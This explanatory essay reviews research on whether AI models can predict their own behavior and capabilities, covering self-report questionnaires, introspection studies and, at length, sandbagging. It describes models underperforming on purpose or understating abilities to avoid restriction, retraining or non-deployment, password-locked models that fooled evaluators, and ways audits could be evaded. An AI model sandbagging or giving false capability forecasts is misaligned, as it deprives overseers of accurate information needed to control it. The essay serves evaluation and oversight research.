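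Each model went through about 54 versions of each task. The versions differed in random seed, system prompt and temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. They also differed in which of two opposite approaches the questionnaire described, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. A positive correlation therefore means that a model followed an approach more closely in the versions where it had stated a stronger intention to follow it.

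When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the intention questionnaire had an average correlation of +0.40 with behavior in the first three tasks, about as high as in people. The best Big Five traits reached only +0.06 to +0.07. Three of the 88 Big Five correlations were statistically significant, and about four would be expected by chance.

This is the most encouraging result for better questions, but a developer can't use it directly because a deployed model doesn't fill in a questionnaire before each task. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The last column of the table compares a model's behavior in the two set-ups. Its values are high when the versions that showed a behavior most with the questionnaire present also showed it most without the questionnaire.

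| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations | Consistency of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

For sycophancy, the correlation disappeared. The models' answers to the questionnaire stayed fairly stable between set-ups (+0.59), but their behavior did not, and in Qwen 235B it almost completely reversed (−0.96). The questionnaire apparently influenced the behavior it was supposed to predict, because a model that has just evaluated an approach tends to adopt it.

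The honesty result largely held up. The correlation for implicit bias was also stable, but it was negative. A model gave more stereotyped answers in the versions where it stated a firmer intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as agreement with the theory, since people who try hard to suppress a bias can show the same pattern. A developer who believed the stated intention would still have expected less stereotyping, and could have discovered that the relationship was reversed only by running the test.

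Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations when the researchers pooled the tasks. Results also varied greatly among Anthropic's models. In the same-conversation set-up, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest correlation of all the models (+0.75) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest (−0.53).

Giving the models characters to play did not help. With 30 character descriptions, answers became more consistent between conversations, but none of the nine models that had failed the separate-conversation test now passed it. On honesty, the correlation fell from +0.53 to +0.38. A company that gives its model a careful, honest persona might therefore get more consistent statements about care and honesty without a matching change in behavior.

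The +0.53 for honesty is much higher than the +0.04 that Blandfort and Pawar found for self-reports based on a description, but the two figures measure different things. Blandfort and Pawar asked for a frequency and compared it with behavior across different situations, while Kocielnik and colleagues asked for agreement on a rating scale and compared it with behavior in different versions of one situation. The +0.53 correlation doesn't show how often a model would misbehave, which a safety threshold requires. Kocielnik and colleagues also did not ask the models about AI agents in general, so the result doesn't show that the useful answers depended on self-knowledge.

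### Predicting behavior from preferences

A developer could also ask a model what it prefers and predict its behavior from the answer. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested this at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They had five unnamed leading models choose between every pair of 72 entities a user might donate to, and calculated a ranking for each model from its choices. When the models also ranked 36 of the entities directly, the two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.92.

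In separate conversations, simulated users asked the same models for advice or help. How well the preferences predicted the response depended on how closely the request resembled the original question.

| Behavior | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to donate to | rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Division of a $100,000 donation | 0.80 to 0.91 in all five models |
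| Refusals to give donation advice | more refusals for less-preferred entities in all five models (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Accuracy on reading questions that earn money for an entity | higher for preferred entities in two models, mixed or no effect in the rest |
| Success at agent tasks that earn money for an entity | no detectable effect in any model |

The near-perfect result for advice is less impressive than it looks because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are almost the same question. The second prompt also acknowledged that the choice was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to give their own preferences. The refusal result is more useful because a simple ranking predicted which requests a model would resist, even though nobody had asked the model about refusals.

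On the reading questions, a high correlation could accompany a tiny effect. In the model with the strongest relation, accuracy and preference had a rank correlation of 0.64, but accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least-preferred entities to 89.5% for the most-preferred. The direction of an effect could also differ between models. On the same questions, one model refused more often when a less-preferred entity would benefit (0.69), while another refused more often when a preferred one would (−0.54). A developer who knew only the models' preferences could not have predicted the direction for each model.

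Agent tasks matter most for dangerous-capability evaluations, but the evidence from them is weak. Slama and colleagues used 53 general-assistant tasks and 16 cybersecurity tasks, with only each model's five most-preferred and five least-preferred entities, and they warn that the experiment could have missed small effects. They also kept reasoning to a minimum, so the results don't show what a model would do after deliberating about who benefits. *Value Leakage* (2026) did find that, in an agent task ending in a donation, how long models kept trying depended on who would receive the money. Preferences may affect persistence more readily than accuracy, since a model can stop early without getting anything wrong.

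A model's past behavior may predict its later behavior better than its stated preferences do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers in preference tasks with their choices in three games where an agent's own payoff conflicted with a shared interest. When the models were given no persona, their answers suggested more concern for others and for the environment than they showed in the games. Their choices in one game were useful for predicting their choices in another. A developer using this method still has to run at least one of the tests.

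### Allowing a model not to choose

The gap between models' stated preferences and their behavior may come partly from forcing them to choose. If a model has no real preference between privacy and creativity, a forced choice between them is nearly arbitrary, and a ranking built from many such choices will predict its behavior poorly.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on 24 models. They asked each model to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs. They then gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which it had to choose between actions that reflected different values. They ranked the values separately for each set of choices, then calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings.

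With forced choices in both parts, the correlation varied widely between models. It rose markedly when the researchers let models answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons and built the ranking only from the remaining answers. For Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. More capable models also tended to have higher correlations under this procedure (0.58 across 16 models), but not under forced choice.

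The drawback of this improvement is that the models often gave neutral answers. Even the model that did so least gave them in 48% of the abstract comparisons, and at least one model gave only neutral answers. An answer of "depends" could be useful to a developer, since it identifies a question that only a test can settle. But if about half of the answers are neutral, the statements replace much less testing than the correlation of 0.7 suggests.

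When the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. The models declined to choose in so many dilemmas that their remaining choices did not produce a reliable ranking. The good result therefore applies when a model must pick one of two actions. An agent at work can usually do something else, such as ask its user, delay or do part of the task, and the dilemmas did not test these options.

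Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make the models' behavior match their statements by putting each model's ranking of the values into its system prompt before the dilemmas. A few small models became slightly more consistent, but many became less so, including all the Claude models. So a developer can't count on making a model's self-description accurate by telling the model to follow it.

### Training a model to predict its answers

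*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that training can give a model some knowledge of itself. The researchers asked models about answers they would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model read "Suppose you were asked to complete this sentence: Near the summits of Mount" and had to give the second letter of the word it would have written. In a separate conversation, the researchers gave it the sentence itself and checked whether the prediction was right. They did not let the model reason in writing before it predicted.

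Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on kinds of prompts absent from the training data. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

This improvement alone does not show self-knowledge, because a model could learn from the examples what sort of answer it usually gives, as any outsider could. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behavior. If the first model still predicted itself better, it was probably using information that the examples did not contain.

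| Model making the prediction | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behavior better than the other model did, which wouldn't have happened if GPT-4o were simply the better forecaster. Lack of data doesn't explain the gap either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2% in that analysis. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, predicted itself less than one percentage point more accurately than another model did.

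The trained models also learned about the probabilities of their answers, although the training examples gave only the most likely answer and no probabilities. Suppose a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" 70% of the time. On a task of this kind, the average error between Llama's predicted probabilities and its actual frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points after training, while the outside model's error was 21.3 points.

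In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about hypothetical answers. Where its behavior changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%. This is encouraging because, as Blandfort and Pawar found, finetuning can change the behavior that a model is learning to forecast. Still, almost two thirds of these predictions were wrong.

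### Why the advantage disappears on longer answers

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models predict their answers by simulating them. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each in a single pass through its layers. When asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", the model may work out "Fuji" in its earlier layers and extract the "u" in later ones. Another model can't simulate the answer this way, because its layers would produce its own continuation, which may be a different mountain.

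If this explanation is correct, the advantage should disappear when the answer is long. A model can't compute a whole film review in one pass, since each word depends on the words before it. The trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the tone of a review they would write, the main character of a story or the length of a response. Binder and colleagues did not look for the simulation inside the models, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

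Simulation works best for short answers, which developers have little need to forecast. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that asking a model to predict its one-word answer takes about as much effort as getting the answer itself. The expensive evaluations involve hours of work with tools or with a person in a laboratory, which no model could simulate in a single pass.

Training also gave Llama no advantage over a different model in predicting its own behavior on the task closest to a safety test. The task was to predict whether Llama would change an answer after a follow-up such as "Are you sure?". Llama, trained on its own record, was right 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% baseline. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, was right 76.5% of the time. Training therefore produced a fairly good forecast of sycophancy, but one that a different model could make equally well. It also did not clearly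 improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge, except one that closely resembled the training task.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) questions how much Binder and colleagues' positive result shows, because the models needed special training to produce it. Its experiments found no introspection about linguistic knowledge. They accounted for how similar two models' internal predictions were, because models that would give the same answers can predict each other by predicting themselves.

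### What counts as privileged access

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a stricter test of self-knowledge, which requires a model's method of learning about its own internal states to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They reject a definition under which a model introspects whenever an internal state causes it to report that state correctly. By that definition, a patient who reads a thermometer would be introspecting about having a fever.

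They applied this to temperature, the randomness setting, with two GPT and two Gemini models. A model wrote a sentence about a creature such as an elephant or a unicorn, then judged whether its own temperature was high or low. When the researchers asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always answered "high", and when they asked for a factual one, "low", regardless of the actual setting. Other models that saw the same prompt and sentence judged the temperature as well as the model that wrote it, but none did better than chance.

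Temperature is a hard case for self-knowledge, though. Software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities for the next word, so the network can detect it only from the words already chosen. A model that can't report its temperature could still have information about whether it would refuse a request.

The cost requirement is the more useful part of the argument for evaluators. An outsider with access to Llama can give it the sentence about Mount Fuji and read the second letter of the answer. This is more reliable than asking Llama to predict that letter and costs about the same, so the simulation that Binder and colleagues describe seems to fail the stricter test. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite that study as evidence of privileged access in larger, finetuned models. Whether this counts as privileged access depends on whether the outsider may run the model, and a developer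 usually can. Privileged access would then save money only when the behavior itself is expensive to produce.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) add a second requirement. They argue that a model must use information that isn't available from the input alone and also represent its internal states as its own. In their view, simulating an answer meets only the first requirement, because the model uses its ordinary processing without monitoring it.

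They also re-examined experiments that seemed to meet the first. In one, a prompt contradicts a fact that a model knows, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome, and the model has to report which belief is stronger inside it. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the numerical codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before the model had processed them. With three possible answers, the classifier was right 50% to 57% of the time, compared with 42% to 54% for the models. This shows that the models' success is not evidence of access to an internal state. It does not show that the models used the same shortcut, because the classifier learned from many more examples than the 30 given to the models.

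Another of their checks is stronger evidence against self-knowledge. In an earlier experiment, models had learned from examples to report a measurement of their own internal activity, which was related to whether a text described something unethical. When Singh and colleagues replaced it with a measurement unrelated to the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing the more common answer. The models could apparently report the measurement only when they could work it out from the text.

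### Explanations as a source of forecasts

The clearest recent result in favor of self-knowledge comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They didn't ask models to forecast anything. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Another model then predicted what the first would answer about a similar patient who differed in at most two respects, once with the explanation and once without. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

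(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped the predictor more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged access to how they decide.

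Blandfort and Pawar found no such advantage for self-forecasts, but the two results are compatible. In Mayne and colleagues' study, a model explained its decision about one case, and the explanation was used to predict its decision about a nearly identical case. Blandfort and Pawar's models had to estimate how often they would do something across many cases. The advantage Mayne and colleagues found may not require a model to observe its own processing. A model that has learned that age is a major risk factor for heart disease will tend to mention age in its explanations and use it in its next answer. An explanation from a model that had learned different medical facts would be less useful for predicting that answer.

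This suggests a modest use for explanations: after running one version of a test, a developer could use the model's explanation to predict the results of close variants. The explanation would not help with the first version, because the model has to act before it can explain the action. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations also led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight toward four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it followed a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

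In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained the models themselves to predict the effects of such variants. An automated investigator looked for odd behavior in a model's responses and edited the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then showed models their own responses and trained them to predict whether a given edit would change the behavior.

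The trained models improved on new investigations, on prompts from a different source and on a separate test in which prompts contain a hint to the answer. This is an advance because earlier training of this kind had usually carried over only to similar hints. Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that the models use introspection or privileged access, and they point out that anyone with access to a model could make the edit and see what happens. The models also predicted how an edit would affect behavior they had already shown, which is easier than forecasting their behavior in an untested situation.

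### When an accurate forecast is enough

An evaluator deciding whether to run a test needs an accurate forecast, whether or not it comes from introspection. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a measurement of a model's internal activity passes a threshold. The rule doesn't meet their definition of monitoring, but a developer could still use it if it were reliable. Similarly, Llama's 74.5% accuracy in predicting its own sycophancy doesn't become less useful because GPT-4o reached 76.5%.

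But if an outside predictor does equally well, the developer has good reasons to prefer it. Training the outside model leaves the tested model unchanged. The developer can also use the same predictor on several versions of the tested model and check how the predictor's accuracy changes. If the developer asks the tested model instead, it also has to check that model's honesty, because the model may have an incentive to mislead.

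However, an outside predictor needs records of the tested model's behavior. Binder and colleagues used 30,000 examples, which are easy to collect when each answer is a word or a number. No developer could collect nearly as many records of laboratory trials or multi-day computer intrusions. Privileged access would be most valuable for these tasks, because a model that had it could provide information that no record contains. But the experiments that found an advantage for self-prediction or self-explanation used short answers and familiar questions, for which records are plentiful.

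Privileged access would also matter when a model has a tendency that its evaluators have not thought to look for. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites work by Betley and colleagues, who finetuned models toward behaviors such as making risky decisions and found that the models could describe these tendencies when asked. Someone who had seen the finetuning data could have predicted the tendencies without asking. Regulators and outside testers usually have not seen it, so even this kind of report could be new to them and give them a reason to run a test they would otherwise have left out.

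## Why a model might understate what it can do

A model might avoid restrictions or retraining by understating what it can do, an incentive that an outside predictor doesn't have. Sandbagging includes both deliberately failing a test and deliberately understating a capability in a forecast. Researchers have studied deliberate test failure much more, so the evidence on whether models would give false forecasts is mostly indirect.

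### Experiments that told models to fail or why they might

Two experiments from 2024 shaped the later research, and *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes both. In one, van der Weij and colleagues, who introduced the term "sandbagging" for AI models, instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model got questions wrong that it answered correctly under control instructions.

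Meinke and colleagues gave their model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than 50% of the questions correctly. They did not directly tell it to fail, but it scored lower than it did when it wasn't told about the 50% limit, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, object that such results may show only that models follow instructions. They compare the research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of those projects, found from his recordings that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. A prompt can similarly lead a model to the behavior a researcher is looking for. Van der Weij and colleagues had a control condition, but it told the model to answer correctly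 and the main condition didn't, so comparing the two can't show whether the model was following instructions or pursuing an aim of its own.

The objection also applies, less directly, to the experiment by Meinke and colleagues. Their prompt contained a goal and a rule that conflicted with doing well, and a model might treat the rule as a hint about what the user wants. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating experiments on conflicting goals with a harmless cover story, such as which dessert to recommend. Here, a researcher could keep the 50% rule but attach a trivial consequence to it. If the model's score fell just as much, the threat to its deployment would not explain the drop.

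Some later studies still prompt the model to underperform. The sandbagging test in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its prompt threatens the model with deletion if it shows advanced knowledge, says it can avoid this by answering incorrectly, and supplies a wrong answer. This suits the study's purpose of finding out whether models mention the instruction in their reasoning, but it can't show how often a model would underperform without the suggestion.

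*Propensities Please* (2026) presents data-analysis questions as part of a fictional test of whether a model could falsify research. In one version, the prompt states that the model has already answered 10 questions correctly, that developers remove the dangerous skill from any model that exceeds 10, and that it needs a low score to stay deployed. Another version contains only the task. Comparing the two shows whether the added text changes the score, but that text again gives the model a result to aim for.

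How much the objection matters depends on what an experiment is meant to show. Researchers estimating a model's propensity for a behavior need a good control, because almost any model will show the behavior if asked to. If they only want to know whether a model *can* lower its score on selected topics, they can reasonably instruct it to do so. A single clear case can also disprove a general claim, such as a developer's claim that its model always tries its best on tests.

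The instruction to underperform could also come from the developer. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that bad actors could train models to defeat dangerous-capability evaluations. A regulator therefore has reason to care whether models will underperform when told to, even if no model would do so for its own aims. These points justify many of the experiments, but the results don't show how often an ordinary model would sandbag.

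### What developers have found in current models

Records of ordinary evaluations avoid the problem of prompting, because nobody has suggested to the model that it should fail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports an audit of 850 such records: 500 from tests of help with known chemical and biological weapons, 200 from cybersecurity tests and 150 from tests of AI research. The weapons tests used a version of the model without safeguards, which reduces the chance of mistaking a refusal for a lack of skill.

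Another model graded each record for signs of sandbagging or general strangeness and flagged 18. In 16, Opus 5 had found a way to get more points from the automatic scoring but decided against using it because that would be cheating. Using it would have raised the scores but made them a worse measure of the model's skill. The other two were odd answers in DNA synthesis tasks. One left out limitations the model had considered, and the other did not match the model's own description. Anthropic generally saw no sandbagging that would have affected the results, and its monitoring of Opus 5's internal use found none either.

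This audit is better evidence about propensity than a prompted experiment, but it could find only what appeared in the records. Anthropic had similarly checked 1,000 records for Claude Opus 4.6. It argued that a sandbagging model might not always reveal this in its visible reasoning, but probably would at least sometimes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, doubts that this will remain true, particularly for the models where it would matter most.

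Another result in the Opus 5 card supports some of that doubt. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. While an early version of Opus 5 was checking expenses, the tool produced descriptions of a lenient grader who would not care about a double-counted receipt. Neither the prompt nor the model's visible reasoning mentioned a grader. The descriptions may be inaccurate, and this is not an example of sandbagging, but it suggests that a model can take an evaluator into account without mentioning one in its visible reasoning.

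The AI Security Institute also tested whether Claude models would continue work that sabotages safety research. It reports that reasoning and output mismatched at a rate of 1.6% for Opus 5 and 15.6% for Claude Mythos 5. An audit that found no problems in the visible reasoning would therefore be less reassuring for Mythos 5. All the models could tell the institute's evaluations from real use when asked, and the institute reports some evidence that models can act on this without mentioning it.

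### Why overconfidence makes a test harder to fake

To stay below a threshold on purpose, a model would have to control its score, which requires a good forecast of its own success. In their companion post, Barkan and colleagues work out what happens when the forecast is too high.

Suppose a model expects a 90% chance of success on every task but truly passes 60%. It aims for a score of 50%, and it sees one task at a time, so it tries in earnest with some probability *e* and otherwise fails on purpose. It expects to score 0.9 × *e*, and therefore sets

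*e* = 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56.

Its actual score is 0.56 × 0.6, or about 33%. In general,

actual score = target × (true success rate / forecast success rate).

At these success rates, the model will fall a third short of any target. If the target is 50%, it will score 33%. That gap is too large to be chance in a test of reasonable length, since the standard error for 100 tasks is about 5 points.

Barkan and colleagues applied this reasoning to the forecasts and results they had collected on BigCodeBench. No model actually sandbagged. The researchers calculated what each model would have scored if it had aimed for GPT-4.1's score, and assumed that any score below that of Llama Scout, the weakest model in the group, would raise an alarm. Every model would have raised the alarm. Claude Opus 4 would have scored well below both Llama Scout and GPT-4o mini. The result was the same when the researchers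 assumed that the models knew all the questions in advance.

They also gave each model a target of 70% of its own true score. Newer and more capable Claude models came closer to the target than older ones, while the Llama and GPT families showed no trend. If the Claude trend continued, this protection would weaken.

The protection also depends on how hard the test is. A model that can solve every task cannot be overconfident, and van der Weij and colleagues found that models hit a target score fairly accurately on questions that all of them could answer. Barkan and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators set thresholds on tests that include extremely hard questions. They also recommend telling the model as little as possible about its performance during such a test, because a model that knew its true success rate could correct for its overconfidence. A person with the model's past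 results could make the same correction for it.

An evaluator also needs some idea of what the score should have been. A score of 33% is suspicious if a smaller, older model from the same company scored 55%, but it looks like progress if no earlier model had the skill. An understated score would therefore be hardest to notice when a dangerous capability is new.

### Underperformance that evaluators did not detect

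Taylor and colleagues tested how well people can detect a model that hides its abilities. A red team trained five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two performed worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which the red team could use to prove that the skill was still there. The other three did not hide their abilities but were given odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the investigators. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were hiding their abilities.

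The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accusing all three harmless ones. The sandbagging models were hard to catch because the red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked natural. A model trained this way doesn't need to calculate a target score from a self-forecast, so the protection that Barkan and colleagues describe no longer applies.

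The blue team then had another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models. Training on a single correct example from a test restored both sandbagging models to full performance on that test. Training on examples from a different test did not work. Training was less useful for proving that sandbagging had occurred. Some harmless models also improved, so the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

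The study covers a hard case, in which someone has deliberately built the model to deceive. A model that had to reason in writing about when to fail might be easier to catch. But Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden skills may be easier to draw out of password-locked models than out of models that sandbag for other reasons. Their tests also had clear correct answers. An evaluator can easily write a correct example for a multiple-choice question, but not for a computer intrusion that takes days.

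### Looking for scores below chance

Psychologists who suspect a patient of faking memory loss sometimes ask questions with two possible answers. Someone who remembers nothing will get about half of them right by guessing. Guessing would produce 30 or fewer correct answers out of 100 in only about one in 25,000 tests, so a patient who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

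Cacioli tried this method on three small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* (April 2026). He told the models to underperform, as if they were much weaker, on multiple-choice questions with ten options, where guessing would score 10%. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. None of the 12 scores was below chance, and the lowest was 15.6%.

The results for economics show why. The last column covers about a third of the questions, for which Cacioli gave a separate instruction to choose the answer least likely to be correct.

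| | Normal instructions | Told to underperform | Told to choose the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |

Qwen and Phi could avoid correct answers when the instruction was precise, but largely ignored the general request to do badly. Llama did worse when asked, but by favoring certain positions in the list of options rather than by avoiding correct answers. It chose option E or F more than half the time. On physics questions where E was correct, its score rose 33 points when Cacioli told it to underperform.

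In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli tested whether Llama's preference for E came from the questions. He rotated the options so that every answer moved to a new letter. When prompted to sandbag, Llama still chose E about half of the time. Its accuracy was 72% when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A, compared with 38% overall under normal instructions. This pattern would give an evaluator good reason to investigate, even though the overall score was above chance.

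The sign may detect only crude sandbagging. Cacioli found it in one small model under one explicit instruction, and the rate of false alarms is unknown. He notes that a more sophisticated model might spread its wrong answers evenly. A model could also sandbag without scoring below chance, because staying under a realistic threshold requires avoiding far fewer correct answers than dropping to 10%. The model in the target-score example aimed for 50% and scored 33%, well above the 10% expected by chance on a ten-option test.

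### Why a forecast is easier to fake

A model that fakes a poor test result has to fail many tasks in a believable way. Evaluators can inspect its code, commands and written reasoning, and compare its errors with those of other models. Faking a forecast only requires giving a false number. The model that aimed for 50% and scored 33% could simply have forecast 50%. Its overconfidence would not have mattered, because it would not have had to produce a matching score.

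The methods for detecting a faked test don't transfer easily to forecasts. A model that gave high forecasts for the tasks it would fail and low forecasts for those it would pass would have an AUROC below 0.5, which would suggest hidden knowledge, as a below-chance test score does. But a model that forecasts 0% for every task has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, the same as a model that knows nothing about itself.

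Taylor and colleagues' most successful method has the same problem. To restore performance on a test, the blue team needed one correct answer, which it could get from a stronger model. But to train a model to forecast honestly, a developer needs a correct forecast, and can only be sure a forecast is correct by running the test.

A false forecast is easier to expose than a faked test when a model claims it can't do a task at all, because a single success refutes the claim. Evaluators have no such simple check for a faked test score. *Propensities Please* notes that sandbagging is defined relative to an ability that may be unknown. Smaller understatements in forecasts are harder to refute. If a model with a true success rate of 60% forecasts 50%, evaluators need about 100 tests before the gap is twice the standard error.

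### Forecasts that nobody scores

The purpose of asking for forecasts is to avoid tests, but only a test can show that a forecast is wrong. If a developer cancels a test whenever the model answers "I cannot", the developer never finds out whether that answer was true.

Suppose a model can do 40 of 100 dangerous tasks. It answers "I can" for 50 tasks, including 30 it can do, and "I cannot" for the other 50, including 10 it can do. The developer tests only the 50 tasks for which the model answered "I can".

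| | Tasks | Model could do | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can" | 50 | 30 | 20 forecasts were too high |
| "I cannot" | 50 | 10 | nothing |

The only errors that appear in the developer's records are overconfident forecasts. The natural correction is to lower the model's forecasts, as Barkan and colleagues did when they raised GPT-4.1's cut-off for accepting contracts. Here, a stricter cut-off would change some "I can" answers to "I cannot" and cancel more tests, so the developer would miss more dangerous skills while its records seemed to improve.

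If a forecast of 0% cancels the test, training can teach a model to understate its ability even if the model has no aim to deceive. Suppose the developer trains the model to reduce its Brier score, but scores only the forecasts it tests. For a task with a true success rate of 60%, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A forecast of 0% has no penalty because the task is never tested. Training would therefore reward the model for forecasting 0% on every task.

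### How random audits restore a penalty

The developer can close this gap by running some of the cancelled tests anyway, chosen at random so that the model can't predict which ones. In the training example, suppose the developer tests 20% of the tasks with a forecast of 0% and counts each result five times to make up for the 80% it skips. The expected penalty for a forecast of 0% is 0.2 × 5 × 0.6 = 0.6, compared with 0.24 for the honest forecast, so the model does better by forecasting honestly.

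Audits could also deter a model that understates its ability on purpose. Suppose, purely for illustration, that clearance without a test is worth 10 to the model, while exposure of a false claim costs it 50. If the developer audits a share *a* of all claims, the expected gain from a false claim is

10 − 50 × *a*.

At an audit rate of 10%, a false claim has an expected gain of 5. The gain falls to zero at 20%, and above that rate honesty is the better choice. This assumes that the model keeps the benefit of clearance until an audit exposes it. If exposure also removes the benefit, the expected gain at audit rate *a* is 10 × (1 − *a*) − 50 × *a*, and honesty is the better choice once *a* exceeds about 17%.

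The calculation fails if the model can sandbag the audit too. If an audit exposes a false claim with probability *s*, the expected gain from making one becomes 10 − 50 × *a* × *s*, where *a* is the share of claims audited. With *s* at 50%, the developer has to audit more than 40% of claims to make the expected gain negative. If *s* is below 20%, the expected gain stays positive even when the developer audits every claim.

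Auditing forecasts may give the model a new reason to fail tests on purpose. If the developer penalizes a mismatch between forecast and result, a model that has said it cannot do a task avoids the penalty by failing, and its forecast is recorded as accurate. An audit therefore has to be harder to fake than an ordinary test. Taylor and colleagues recommend training the model on correct examples from the same test to remove possible sandbagging, but this requires permission to retrain the model, which outside auditors may not have.

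The size of the penalty also matters. If a model gains 10 from each of ten false claims and faces a fixed penalty of 50 when exposed, it gains 100 and loses 50, so it comes out ahead even if exposure is certain. To deter this, the penalty would have to grow with the number of false claims, or one discovery would have to cancel the benefit of them all. A developer could do the latter by responding to a single false "I cannot" with every test it had skipped.

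It is also unclear whether a model would respond to such incentives. The models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment took stated payoffs into account, but the sums were small and each result came before the next contract. A model audited months after its forecast may not treat the outcome as a penalty. A developer can apply the penalty in training instead, but training can change the behavior being forecast, as Blandfort and Pawar found when they trained models on their own records.

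The developer also has a stake in the answer, and its incentives are easier to predict than the model's. A fine for claims that an independent audit refutes would discourage the developer from making false ones, even if penalties had no effect on the model.

### Lying, ignorance and trained modesty

A model's false "I cannot" may be a lie, meaning that the model has information that it can do the task and denies it. It may also come from ignorance, if nothing in training gave the model information about its success at such tasks. Or the model may have learned in training to understate its abilities, regardless of the task or what it stands to gain.

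Refusal training can accidentally make a model understate its abilities if the model learns to answer "I can't help with that" even when asked what it can do. Taylor and colleagues describe a related risk for tests, in which a model trained only to stop refusing openly may learn to give poor answers instead. An incomplete attempt to remove a dangerous skill could also leave a model that fails the test but still has the skill.

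Research on whether models claim to be conscious offers an analogy. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) measures how often 115 models deny having preferences or experiences, and argues that developers have trained them to do so. It raises the question of why anyone should trust a model's statements about its capabilities if training has shaped its statements about itself in this way. The paper, which lists the Claude model as a co-author, doesn't answer this question because it didn't test statements about capability. It did find that models that had chosen to write creatively about consciousness were less likely to deny it later in the same conversation, so their denials are a poor guide to any fixed property of the models.

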